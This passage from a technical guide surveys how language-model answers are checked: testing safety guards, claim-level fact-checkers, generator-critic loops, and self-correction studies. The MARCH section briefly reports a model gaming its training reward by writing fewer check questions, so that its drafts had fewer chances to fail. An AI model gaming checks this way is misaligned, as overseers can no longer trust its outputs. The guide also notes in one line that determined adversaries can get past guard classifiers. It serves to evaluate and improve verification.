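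Some of the test examples should be newer than the guard. According to *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on 1.19 million in-house samples, and Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard also rely on in-house data. Outsiders can't check whether that data includes items from public tests. A scam that first appeared last month can't have been in the training data of a guard released last year. New examples also test how well the guard handles new slang and drug names, which will come up every week in real use. The team should keep these examples private, or they may end up in the next version's training data.

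Operators should rerun the whole test before any upgrade. In *GuardSet-X*, the average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29.4% with the first Llama Guard to 60.5% with the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5% to 69.2%. But F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7% with Llama Guard 3 to 73.4% with Llama Guard 4. A platform whose main problem is hate speech could upgrade, see a better average, and catch less hate speech.

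Determined adversaries can still get past classifiers, so a good result on this test describes ordinary use and not a deliberate attack.

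## Checking an answer's claims against evidence

An answer can pass every policy check and still be false. Giving the generator the right documents reduces false claims but doesn't eliminate them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the latest models of four leading developers summarized documents. The test counted a statement as a hallucination if the source document didn't support it, and the models' hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

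Most methods for catching such statements follow four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. Find evidence for each claim, such as a passage from the company's files or a web page.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Delete, correct or mark the claims that fail.

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's assistant about changing a Saver ticket. The assistant replies, "Your Saver ticket is nonrefundable. You can change it for $50. We'll email the new ticket within an hour." The airline's fare rules contain two relevant sentences: "Saver tickets are nonrefundable. Changes cost $75."

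| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Saver ticket is nonrefundable | "Saver tickets are nonrefundable" | Supported | Keep |
| A passenger can change a Saver ticket for $50 | "Changes cost $75" | Contradicted | Correct to $75 |
| The airline emails a changed ticket within an hour | None | Not covered | Delete or mark as unconfirmed |

The splitting step also replaces "it" with "a Saver ticket", because a search for "change it for $50" would find little. Only the second claim can be corrected, since the evidence supplies the right figure, while the third may well be true.

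The available evidence often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They found support for 49% of the claims and contradicting evidence for 13%. For 29%, the available pages weren't enough to decide. A system that deleted every unsupported claim would therefore have deleted more than twice as many undecided claims as contradicted ones. The checking cost about $7.50 per claim, which is far too much for screening ordinary answers by hand.

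### The support test

The third step is to test whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. The fact-checking rail in NeMo Guardrails uses a general language model for this test. The sample prompt in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* calls for a yes or no answer.

The rail checks the answer as a whole. The correct verdict on the Saver ticket answer is "no", and the standard response is to refuse, so the passenger never sees the one sentence that was right. Splitting the answer before checking it would let the application keep that sentence.

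A "yes" means only that the file supports the answer. If the airline raised the fee to $90 yesterday and the file still lists $75, the rail passes the outdated answer and rejects the correct one. A more capable model wouldn't fix this, because the prompt restricts it to the file.

The rail runs only if the application sets a variable named "check_facts" to true before the answer. An assistant can therefore check answers about refunds, for example, and skip small talk, but a developer who lists the rail and forgets the variable gets no check. The rail blocks answers that score below 0.5, but the model replies only yes or no, so adjusting that threshold shouldn't change anything. If a reasoning model uses up its token allowance before reaching a verdict, the rail scores the answer 0 and blocks it.

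Other prompts have the model choose one of three verdicts. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses "Support", "Contradict" and "Not Enough Evidence" for scientific claims. Its prompt also instructs the model to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". Separating "Contradict" from "Not Enough Evidence" lets an application correct a contradicted claim and only flag one that lacks evidence.

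Rebedea and colleagues tested NVIDIA's rail in 2023 on MS MARCO, a collection of questions with answers and source passages. Half the test answers were grounded in the passage, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had rewritten the other half to look similar but go beyond it. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo judged about 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a generator makes by accident.

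### Purpose-built checkers

NVIDIA recommends a model built for the task if the general model doesn't follow the prompt reliably, and its toolkit supports two such models. AlignScore, which builds on the small language model RoBERTa, scores how consistent an answer is with the documents. Its larger version has 355 million parameters. Lynx, from Patronus AI, detects hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents and has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA gives no accuracy figures for either model.

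*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters and the unusual training data behind it. A sentence often contains several facts, and the support for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the source. Earlier checkers handled both situations badly. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 build examples in which the checker has to combine sentences:

1. A model splits a claim into facts.
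2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If the fact no longer follows from what remains, this version doesn't support the claim.

For the claim that a Saver ticket includes a bag, the pair might be "Saver includes everything in Basic" and "Basic includes a bag". Removing either sentence leaves a document that still mentions the right subject but no longer supports the claim. A second method removes sentences from documents written by people. MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 examples from these two methods and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, while AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples.

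The usual measure for these checkers is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. On ten datasets of claims labeled by people, MiniCheck scored 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3% and AlignScore 70.4%. Checking all of the roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

The price per check matters because one answer can need many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

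Checking whole sentences instead of splitting them into facts reduces the number of checks. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. It still helps find evidence and show a user which part of a sentence failed, but it doesn't clearly improve the verdicts.

Checkers have also become small enough to run on limited hardware. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a one-billion-parameter checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

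### How well checkers did in late 2026

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that began with MiniCheck, now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. In November 2026 the five best published systems averaged between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. The best of them, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.51% for GauntletScore, which they sell. Their margin of error is about a point in each direction, so the ranking at the top means little. Scores have risen roughly five points in the two and a half years since MiniCheck, though the benchmark has since gained a dataset.

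GauntletScore combines three models from different companies. Two commercial decision models check every claim, and a general model also checks it unless both are confident that the evidence supports it. A contradiction counts only if two models find it. The next table compares the combined system with the first two models used alone.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
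|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| First decision model | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Second decision model | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

The two decision models each miss a third of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore misses fewer, but wrongly rejects nearly one supported claim in five.

As with policy checks, the practical effect of those errors depends on the base rate. In the largest dataset, RAGTruth, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. At the reported rates, GauntletScore would catch about 1,150 of them and wrongly flag about 2,280 supported claims, so a third of its flags would be correct. The first decision model would catch about 1,000 and wrongly flag about 1,100. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy on this dataset, 87.8% to 85.8%, but it wrongly flags nearly eight more supported claims for each additional unsupported claim it catches.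 A product that deletes flagged sentences might therefore work better with the first decision model, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

GauntletScore's clearest advantage is on long news articles with summaries of several sentences, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and the first decision model caught 21. The difference came partly from judging a summary one sentence at a time, which exposes a single wrong name or date among correct details. So dividing a passage into sentences can help even if dividing sentences into facts doesn't. But GauntletScore's strictness also leads it to reject more supported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the first decision model, and some of those it rejected were fair paraphrases.

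### When the checker has to find the evidence

LLM-AggreFact supplies the document for each claim, but real systems have to find it. Niwa and colleagues measured how much harder this makes the task. They tested four small open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, using F1 averaged over the three verdicts. When the models received the exact passage that settles the claim, they scored between 69% and 77%. When they had to find it among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored between 46% and 71%. Most of the commercial models' drop came from reading a longer extract instead of the deciding passage, and little came from having to choose among pages.

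A small checker can misjudge a claim when it also sees the rest of the answer. Niwa and colleagues added the user's question and the full response to the prompt, with an instruction to judge only the one claim. The share of claims that the open model LLM-jp-4 labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the prompt included the passage needed to decide. All four open models got much worse, apparently because they treated the rest of the answer as evidence. The commercial models changed much less. A developer who uses a small checker should probably give it only a self-contained claim and the evidence.

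All six models were also less accurate on the claims where errors matter most, those that directly answer the question. Their accuracy on these was 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points lower than on supplementary claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three models. Sonnet 5 had the best overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but scored 67.0% on direct answers, below GPT-5.1's 70.7%. For the Saver ticket, missing an error in the fee would do more damage than missing one in the delivery time of an email, so a team testing a checker should score the two kinds of claim separately.

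### Checking without evidence

When there is nothing to compare an answer with, NeMo's hallucination rail uses a variation of SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that looks for disagreement among several answers from the same generator. By default, each check requires the generator to write two more full answers, with enough randomness for the wording and details to vary, before the rail compares the answers.

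The method assumes that invented details vary from one answer to the next. If a generator hasn't learned an obscure poet's year of birth, it may produce 1931, then 1944, then 1928. If it has learned the year, it should give the same one each time.

The assumption fails when the generator has learned something false. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer with probability q each time, independently, and the rail flags any disagreement. The chance that an error passes with n extra answers is:

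chance of passing = qⁿ

With two extra answers, an error passes in 9% of cases if the generator repeats it 30% of the time, and in 90% if the generator repeats it 95% of the time. Ten extra answers would lower the 90% to 60%, but no number of answers helps if the generator always repeats the error. For example, a generator trained when the airline charged $50 may give that figure every time, so the answers will all agree and the rail will pass them. The rail can also flag correct answers. If the generator gives the right year 80% of the time, checking it against two extra answers will wrongly flag it in 36% of cases.

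Rebedea and colleagues tested the rail on just 20 questions, all with false premises, such as "When was the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico established?" Any reply that didn't recognize the problem counted as a failure. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 failed on every question, and the rail intercepted 70% of those failures. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised the success rate from 65% to 95%, or to 90% according to the paper's appendix, a difference of one question. The test had no ordinary questions, so a rail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It also didn't measure how often a generator repeats the same false statement, which is what a developer would most need to know.

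### FActScore and SAFE

Two methods for long answers carry out the full procedure automatically. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and compared them with Wikipedia. The score is simple:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

The Saver ticket answer would score one third. One verdict per sentence would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

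People first checked the facts, at $4 per biography. When two people judged the same facts, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the biography. Min and colleagues then automated the checking. A language model splits the biography into facts, a search tool retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and another model labels each fact true or false.

The reported error rate of below 2% is for the overall score, not for the verdicts on single facts. If a checker wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others, the score comes out exactly right. Random labels came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's true score because that score was near 50%. The low error rate also depends on choosing the best version of the checker for each generator. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI, a generator with web search.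 In screening, each verdict determines what happens to a sentence, so wrong verdicts matter even if they cancel out in the overall score.

SAFE, Google DeepMind's checker, searches the web instead of Wikipedia. It splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone, and drops those that seem irrelevant to the question. It then runs up to five Google searches on each remaining fact and gives a verdict. *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-3.5-turbo as the model used for these steps.

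*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human raters on 786 facts from biographies. The raters could use the whole internet. The table includes BAFE, the researchers' own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Method | Agreement with raters | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
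|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's figure is low mostly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, while the raters could use any source. SAFE's searches often returned the same results again or snippets without enough context, which may be why BAFE did better with one search than SAFE did with five. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the times, but all three methods are better suited to measuring a generator than to screening a live chat.

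According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting facts works only for biographies. *VERISCORE* (2024) criticizes SAFE for discarding valid claims as irrelevant and for testing its accuracy only on biographies, despite applying it to 38 topics. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighboring sentences as context, so it doesn't need the separate rewriting step.

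Automatic checkers also tend to underestimate generators' error rates. *Verify with Caution* (2025) includes a test in which people labeled 76.2% of GPT-3's individual statements and 79.4% of Flan-UL2's as errors. GPT-4-turbo labeled 63.0% and 68.8% as errors, and MiniCheck labeled 68.3% and 67.8%, which reverses the ranking of the two generators.

With that caution, such measurements can still suggest simple improvements. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the facts in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were supported, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. Early mistakes didn't seem to cause later ones, since the accuracy of the rest barely changed when the researchers put a false date in the first sentence. The model apparently ran out of facts it could state reliably, so asking for a shorter answer may prevent some errors that a checker would otherwise have to catch.

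### Errors that get past the evidence

A checker can work as designed and still pass a false claim because the source is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a film producer with "various" awards for a film, while a table on the same page listed only one. For a company, old documents are a more common danger. MiniCheck, for instance, counts a claim as supported if any one document supports it. If the airline's files contain both this year's fee of $75 and last year's fee of $50, an answer that gives the old fee passes. Telling the checker today's date is not a dependable fix. When Niwa and colleagues stated the date of the evidence, it made a significant difference for only three of their six models. It is safer to remove expired documents before the search and to limit web evidence to approved sources, as Niwa and colleagues did with a list of government, academic,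 media and company sites.

A citation can be real and still not support the sentence it follows. In the biographies by Perplexity AI, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so checking only that the cited pages exist would not have identified the unsupported sentences. The system has to read the page, and small models often get this wrong. *RefVerifier* (2026) tested whether models could judge if a scientific paper supports the statement citing it. The small model GPT-5.4-nano was right on 59% to 65% of 100 claims when given the relevant passages, depending on how much it reasoned. It was right on 54% to 58% when the tool found the passages itself. A larger model did better but cost more.

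Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition. The checker then looks for evidence of a forecast that the answer never made. Of 451 facts that SAFE extracted, 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. *VeriFact* adds a step in which other models compare the facts with the original text and repair them. This reduced incomplete facts by 19.2% relative to the best alternative, so most of the problem remained. For short answers, checking whole sentences avoids much of this problem.

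An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true. One biography of Mary I of England described her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Each statement was accurate, so the omission did not lower the biography's FActScore. Similarly, "changes cost $75" is true but unhelpful if the passenger also has to pay the difference in fare. A claim-by-claim check does not look for missing information. It also usually gives every claim the same weight, so nine correct details can outweigh a wrong answer to the question itself. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) challenges this equal weighting.

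Finally, the search may find nothing useful. FActScore rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it searched an actor's Wikipedia page, and the fact was on the film's page. A wider search would fix that case, but not most of the unresolved claims in Niwa and colleagues' data. Their annotators had at least one page for all but two of the 1,913 claims, but the pages often didn't contain the answer.

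Letting unconfirmed claims through is risky, because language models invent more on obscure subjects, where evidence is also hardest to find. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. A travel assistant could reasonably keep a sentence about email delivery and label it unconfirmed, but an unconfirmed drug dose should be removed from the answer.

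## Building a generator and critic pair

The checkers in the previous section return a verdict on each claim, and the application deletes or marks the claims that fail. A critic returns objections instead, and the generator can use them to write a better answer. The two form a loop:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The critic reviews the draft and either approves it or returns objections.
3. The generator revises the draft.
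4. The critic checks the revised version, because a revision can introduce a new error.
5. The loop stops when the critic approves or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.

A developer can build a generator and critic pair with two prompts and a little code that passes text between the models. The harder part is deciding which model to use as the critic, what input it gets and what it may do.

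### Choices in the loop

The critic can be the generator with a different prompt, or another model. Using one model is simpler and keeps the data with one supplier, but a model that got a date wrong in the draft will often accept it on review. A second model may have learned the right date, though different models also share some errors.

A critic that receives the user's question, the draft and the sources can notice a missing caveat or two sentences that contradict each other. But the draft can also bias the critic, as the full answer did with the small models that Niwa and colleagues tested. A critic that sees only questions about the facts avoids this bias, but it can't tell whether the draft leaves something out. A long report may justify both kinds of review.

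Without tools, the critic can check an output only against its training and the sources it receives. If it receives the same sources as the generator, it can catch a misreading but probably not an outdated document. A search tool lets it find newer evidence, and a code interpreter lets it redo a calculation.

A critic that rewrites the draft saves a model call, but its own sentences go unchecked. If the critic can only object, the developer gets a record of what changed and why, and the generator can reject mistaken objections. An objection is useful when the critic quotes the disputed sentence, states the problem and cites the evidence. The code can then discard any objection without evidence.

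The critic's instructions should cover the wording and limits of a result as well as its facts and figures. In *The Monday Morning Agent*, Ismay and Smith (2026) used an analyst agent to test a common claim about football and a second agent to check the analysis for problems with its evidence, numbers, wording and limits. The second agent caught errors that changed the meaning of a result even when the counts were correct. An analyst agent could make this kind of error by correctly counting that teams won 30 of the 50 games in which they scored first, and then writing that scoring first wins games.

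The system also needs a rule for objections that remain after the last round. If the code sends the latest draft anyway, the critic's final objection has no effect. The code could instead delete the disputed claim, add a note that the evidence conflicts, ask a third model, or hold the answer for human review.

### One exchange, call by call

Suppose a user asks who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was and what she won it for. The generator and the critic are different models. The critic sees the question and the draft and can search the web, but it may only raise objections. The exchange is invented, but the facts about the prizes are real.

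| Step | Model calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | "Marie Curie, in 1903, for discovering radium." |
| Critic writes a search query | 1 | "Marie Curie Nobel Prize 1903 citation" |
| Critic reads the results and objects | 1 | The year is right, but the reason belongs to her second prize. |
| Revision | 1 | "Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 prize in physics for research on radiation." |
| Second check | 1 | Approved |

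The critic's evidence is the two official Nobel citations. The 1903 physics prize honored Marie and Pierre Curie's joint research on radiation, and they shared the prize with Henri Becquerel. The 1911 chemistry prize honored Marie Curie's discovery of radium and polonium. The critic passes both citations to the generator with its objection, so the generator doesn't have to search again.

The exchange takes five model calls and one search, compared with one call for an unchecked answer. A correct draft would have needed only three calls: the draft, the query and the approval. If 80% of drafts pass the first check and the rest need one revision, the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5, or 3.4 calls per answer.

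### The designs behind the loop

In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., March 2023), one model writes a draft, then critiques and revises it up to four times. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue, code and acronym generation. The gains were largest on tasks where quality depends partly on taste. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies beat its first drafts in 74.6% of comparisons.

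On math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model's feedback was the weak point. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math answers was that everything looked good.

CRITIC, which Gou and colleagues published in May 2023, gives the model tools to review its drafts. It checks factual answers with a search engine, runs math programs in a Python interpreter, and measures toxicity with Perspective API. With ChatGPT, CRITIC raised accuracy by 7.0 points on three sets of math problems and F1 by 7.7 points on three sets of factual questions. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. Without the tools, much of the improvement disappeared, and some scores fell below those of the first drafts.

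Chain-of-Verification, published by Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta in September 2023, has a model check its own answer without tools. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers them separately and then revises the draft. This can work because models are often more accurate on a narrow question than in a long answer. Llama 65B got only about 17% of the names right when asked for lists, such as politicians born in a certain city, but answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about each name separately.

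On biographies, Chain-of-Verification raised the FActScore, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that the method removed mostly unsupported facts, which fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

The researchers also tested how much hiding the draft helps. The FActScore was 60.8% when the model wrote the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in view, and 63.7% when it answered each question separately without seeing the draft. Adding a step that explicitly compared the answers with the draft raised the score to 71.4%, a larger gain than hiding the draft produced.

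### How MARCH hides the draft

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, turned a similar procedure into a training method. One model plays three roles, each with its own prompt:

- The solver reads the user's question and the retrieved documents, and writes a draft.
- The proposer reads the draft and turns each important number into a question with that number as its answer.
- The checker reads the questions and the documents, but not the draft or the proposer's answers, and answers the questions.

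If the airline's assistant writes that changing a Saver ticket costs $50, the proposer writes a question such as "How many dollars does it cost to change a Saver ticket?" and stores the answer 50. The checker reads the fare rules and answers 75, and the mismatch reveals the error. The checker never saw the $50, so it could not simply confirm that figure.

The checker must state its evidence before each answer, and must reply "Cannot answer" if the documents don't contain the number. During training it answers each question several times, and the most common response is used as its answer. Because the questions ask only for numbers, a program can easily compare the two sets of answers. But every other kind of claim goes unchecked, so the draft about Marie Curie would pass because 1903 is the right year.

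An example from Li and colleagues shows further limits. A user asks about the symptoms of an unusual form of parkinsonism on Guadeloupe. The draft gives a rate of "52–59%" for hallucinations, and the proposer writes questions about the lower and upper ends of the range. The checker finds 52% for one group of patients in one document and 59% for a different group in another. Both numbers match, but a reader could easily take them as a range for all patients. The questions also reveal that the draft gave a range, so hiding the draft from the checker doesn't hide how the draft framed the facts. The proposer also writes no question about the draft's claim that the rate of tremor is above 50%.

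### Training the solver and checker together

MARCH needs no correct answers for its training questions, because it rewards agreement between the solver and the checker:

reward = 0 if every number matches, −1 otherwise

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a draft with one mismatched number out of ten gets −1, the same as a draft with ten mismatches. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty equal to the share of mismatches, which would be −0.1 for the first draft. The average over seven test scores was 61.3% with the all-or-nothing reward and 55.5% with the proportional one.

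The solver's draft and the checker's answers receive the same reward. The proposer, solver and checker share one set of weights, so training improves both the writing and the checking. But a draft can agree with the checker's answers and still be inaccurate, and a draft with fewer numbers has fewer chances to fail. The proposer wrote fewer and fewer questions during training, and requiring at least three per draft largely stopped the decline.

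Li and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on either 4,721 biomedical questions or 9,000 general ones. The table shows test results for how well a model keeps to its documents and judges other answers against them.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench (average) | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
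| ContextualJudgeBench | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |

Training the checker as well as the solver helped most on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Average accuracy on three sets of these questions was 19.3% before training. Training on the general data raised it to 31.6% when only the solver's drafts earned rewards and to 37.8% when the checker's answers did too. On FACTS Grounding, however, rewarding the checker's answers as well lowered the score from 80.1% to 76.6%.

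These are large improvements for a small model, but the scores are probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 training steps and reported the scores of the copy with the highest average on the same tests. They also had another model grade eight answers to each question and took the majority verdict, while a user gets only one answer. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, improved less, by about 11 points across the seven scores, compared with around 20 for Llama.

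The results also don't show how much hiding the draft contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't train a version in which the checker could see it. The tests appear to score the trained model without a proposer or checker, so MARCH is better evidence for training a generator this way than for running a critic on every answer.

A developer can still use the three prompts with an ordinary generator. Each answer would take three calls before any revision: one for the draft, one for the questions and one for the checker. Checking names and reasons as well as numbers would probably need a fourth call to judge whether two differently worded answers agree.

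### Microsoft's Critique feature

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that searches the web and a company's files and writes reports. In March 2026, Microsoft added Critique, a feature in which OpenAI's GPT drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery. Claude checks accuracy, completeness and citations, according to GeekWire's *GPT drafts, Claude critiques*, and Microsoft expects to eventually let the models swap roles.

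Claude seems to improve the report itself instead of sending objections back to GPT. Microsoft describes a second pass with Claude "to strengthen structure and completeness". Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) explains a related feature, Council, in which two models write separate reports and a cover letter describes where they agree and differ. Users can therefore see the disagreements, but they have to spend more time settling them.

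Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks that Perplexity drew from real requests to its research agent. DRACO grades reports on accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.9%, above Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. These figures imply scores of roughly 57 and 50. The reported standard error is 1.9 points, so if it applies to the gap, the true difference is plausibly between about 3 and 11 points.

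This comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because Researcher and Perplexity's agent also differ in their searches, their prompts and the model that writes the draft. Measuring that effect would require running Researcher on the same tasks with and without Critique. Microsoft may have done so, since Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) quotes Microsoft's claim that the design "exceeds traditional single model approaches". But the claim has no figure attached and could just as well refer to other companies' systems. The 7.0 points are evidence that the whole product did well, so a team deciding whether to add a critic shouldn't expect the same gain.

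The grading adds more uncertainty because, as Steel.dev warns, a DRACO score depends heavily on the model that grades the reports. Microsoft took its rivals' scores from the original paper, so the comparison is fair only if its own grading closely followed the paper's. Microsoft also left out OpenAI's newer research agent based on GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly*.

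The largest improvement, 3.33 points, was in breadth and depth of analysis, according to Microsoft, as quoted in longform.social's *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026). If so, Critique may help as much by filling gaps in a report as by removing false statements. That is useful in research, but a company that wants fewer false claims should check the accuracy score separately.

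In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) planned to make Critique generally available in July, but its late-November roadmap (Microsoft, 2026) still listed the feature as in development, with general availability due in December. Until then, only customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, can use it. Their administrators must allow Anthropic's models, and users choose Critique from a menu.

### What extra rounds cost

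If the critic checks the draft and every revision, the number of model calls is:

calls = 2 + 2 × revisions + calls the critic uses for searches

An answer with no revisions and no searches takes two calls, and one with three revisions takes eight. Some calls use more computation than others, because most of it can go to rereading documents. Suppose the generator reads 10,000 tokens of documents and writes a 300-token answer, and the critic replies with 120 tokens. If both models reread everything at each step, they read about 41,000 tokens in total for an answer with one revision, compared with 10,000 for the draft alone. Giving the generator only its draft, the objection and the relevant passage for the revision would cut about 10,000 tokens from that total. A server can also reuse its work on the documents, but only when the same model rereads them.

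The steps have to run in order, so the user also waits longer. At 60 tokens a second, the 300-token draft takes five seconds to write, the critique two, the revision five and the second check up to two, or about 14 seconds in total. A second revision and check would bring the total to about 21. Without a critic, the answer could start streaming almost immediately. The delay would be annoying in a live chat but would hardly matter for a report that takes several minutes to research.

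Raising the limit on revision rounds doesn't necessarily add much to the average compute per draft. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error, the critic catches 12 of these and never objects to a correct draft, and the first revision fixes 10 of the 12. At most 2 of the 100 drafts would then go through a second revision.

| Limit | Model calls for 100 answers | Answers still wrong |
|---|---|---|
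| No critic | 100 | 20 |
| One revision | 224 | 10 |
| Two revisions | 228 | 8 or more |

Checking all 100 drafts accounts for most of the added calls. Only two answers reach the second revision, so it adds four calls and can fix at most two errors. The critic missed the other eight errors on the first check, and more rounds with the same critic won't help because those drafts have already left the loop. Better evidence or a different critic might catch them. If the critic often objects to correct drafts, extra rounds add more calls and can replace right answers with wrong ones.

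A loop that always revises gains less with each round. On a Self-Refine task that required using 20 to 30 given words in a sentence, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first revision, 46.7 after the second and 49.7 after the third. Each revision took two model calls, but the first added 11.3 points and the third only 3.0.

For most products, checking only selected answers will save more than lowering the limit on rounds. For example, an assistant could run the critic only on answers that contain a price, a deadline or a dose.

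## Testing a critic and finding what it misses

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, so it catches 80 errors, misses 20, and flags 45 right answers. Now suppose half of the errors are shared errors, mistakes the critic would also make and so never catches. If it flags 80% of the other 50, it catches 40 errors and misses 60. Its flags also become less reliable, since 80 of 125 (64%) are correct in the first case but only 40 of 85 (about 47%) in the second.

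This critic could still score 80% on a test made from another model's mistakes. The test has to use drafts from the generator the critic will review to find the errors the two share.

### When a model reviews its own answer

A model that checks itself is the most extreme case of sharing. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no answer key or search tool. Accuracy fell in nearly every test.

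| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, math word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, math word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, math word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so correct answers were never revised. With the key, which a real product would not have, GPT-3.5's math score rose to 84.3%.

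A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. One Self-Refine task is to fit 20 to 30 given words into a sentence. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones often check their work while they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, probably because they had already checked their work while answering.

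Lu and colleagues measure a critic's usefulness by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

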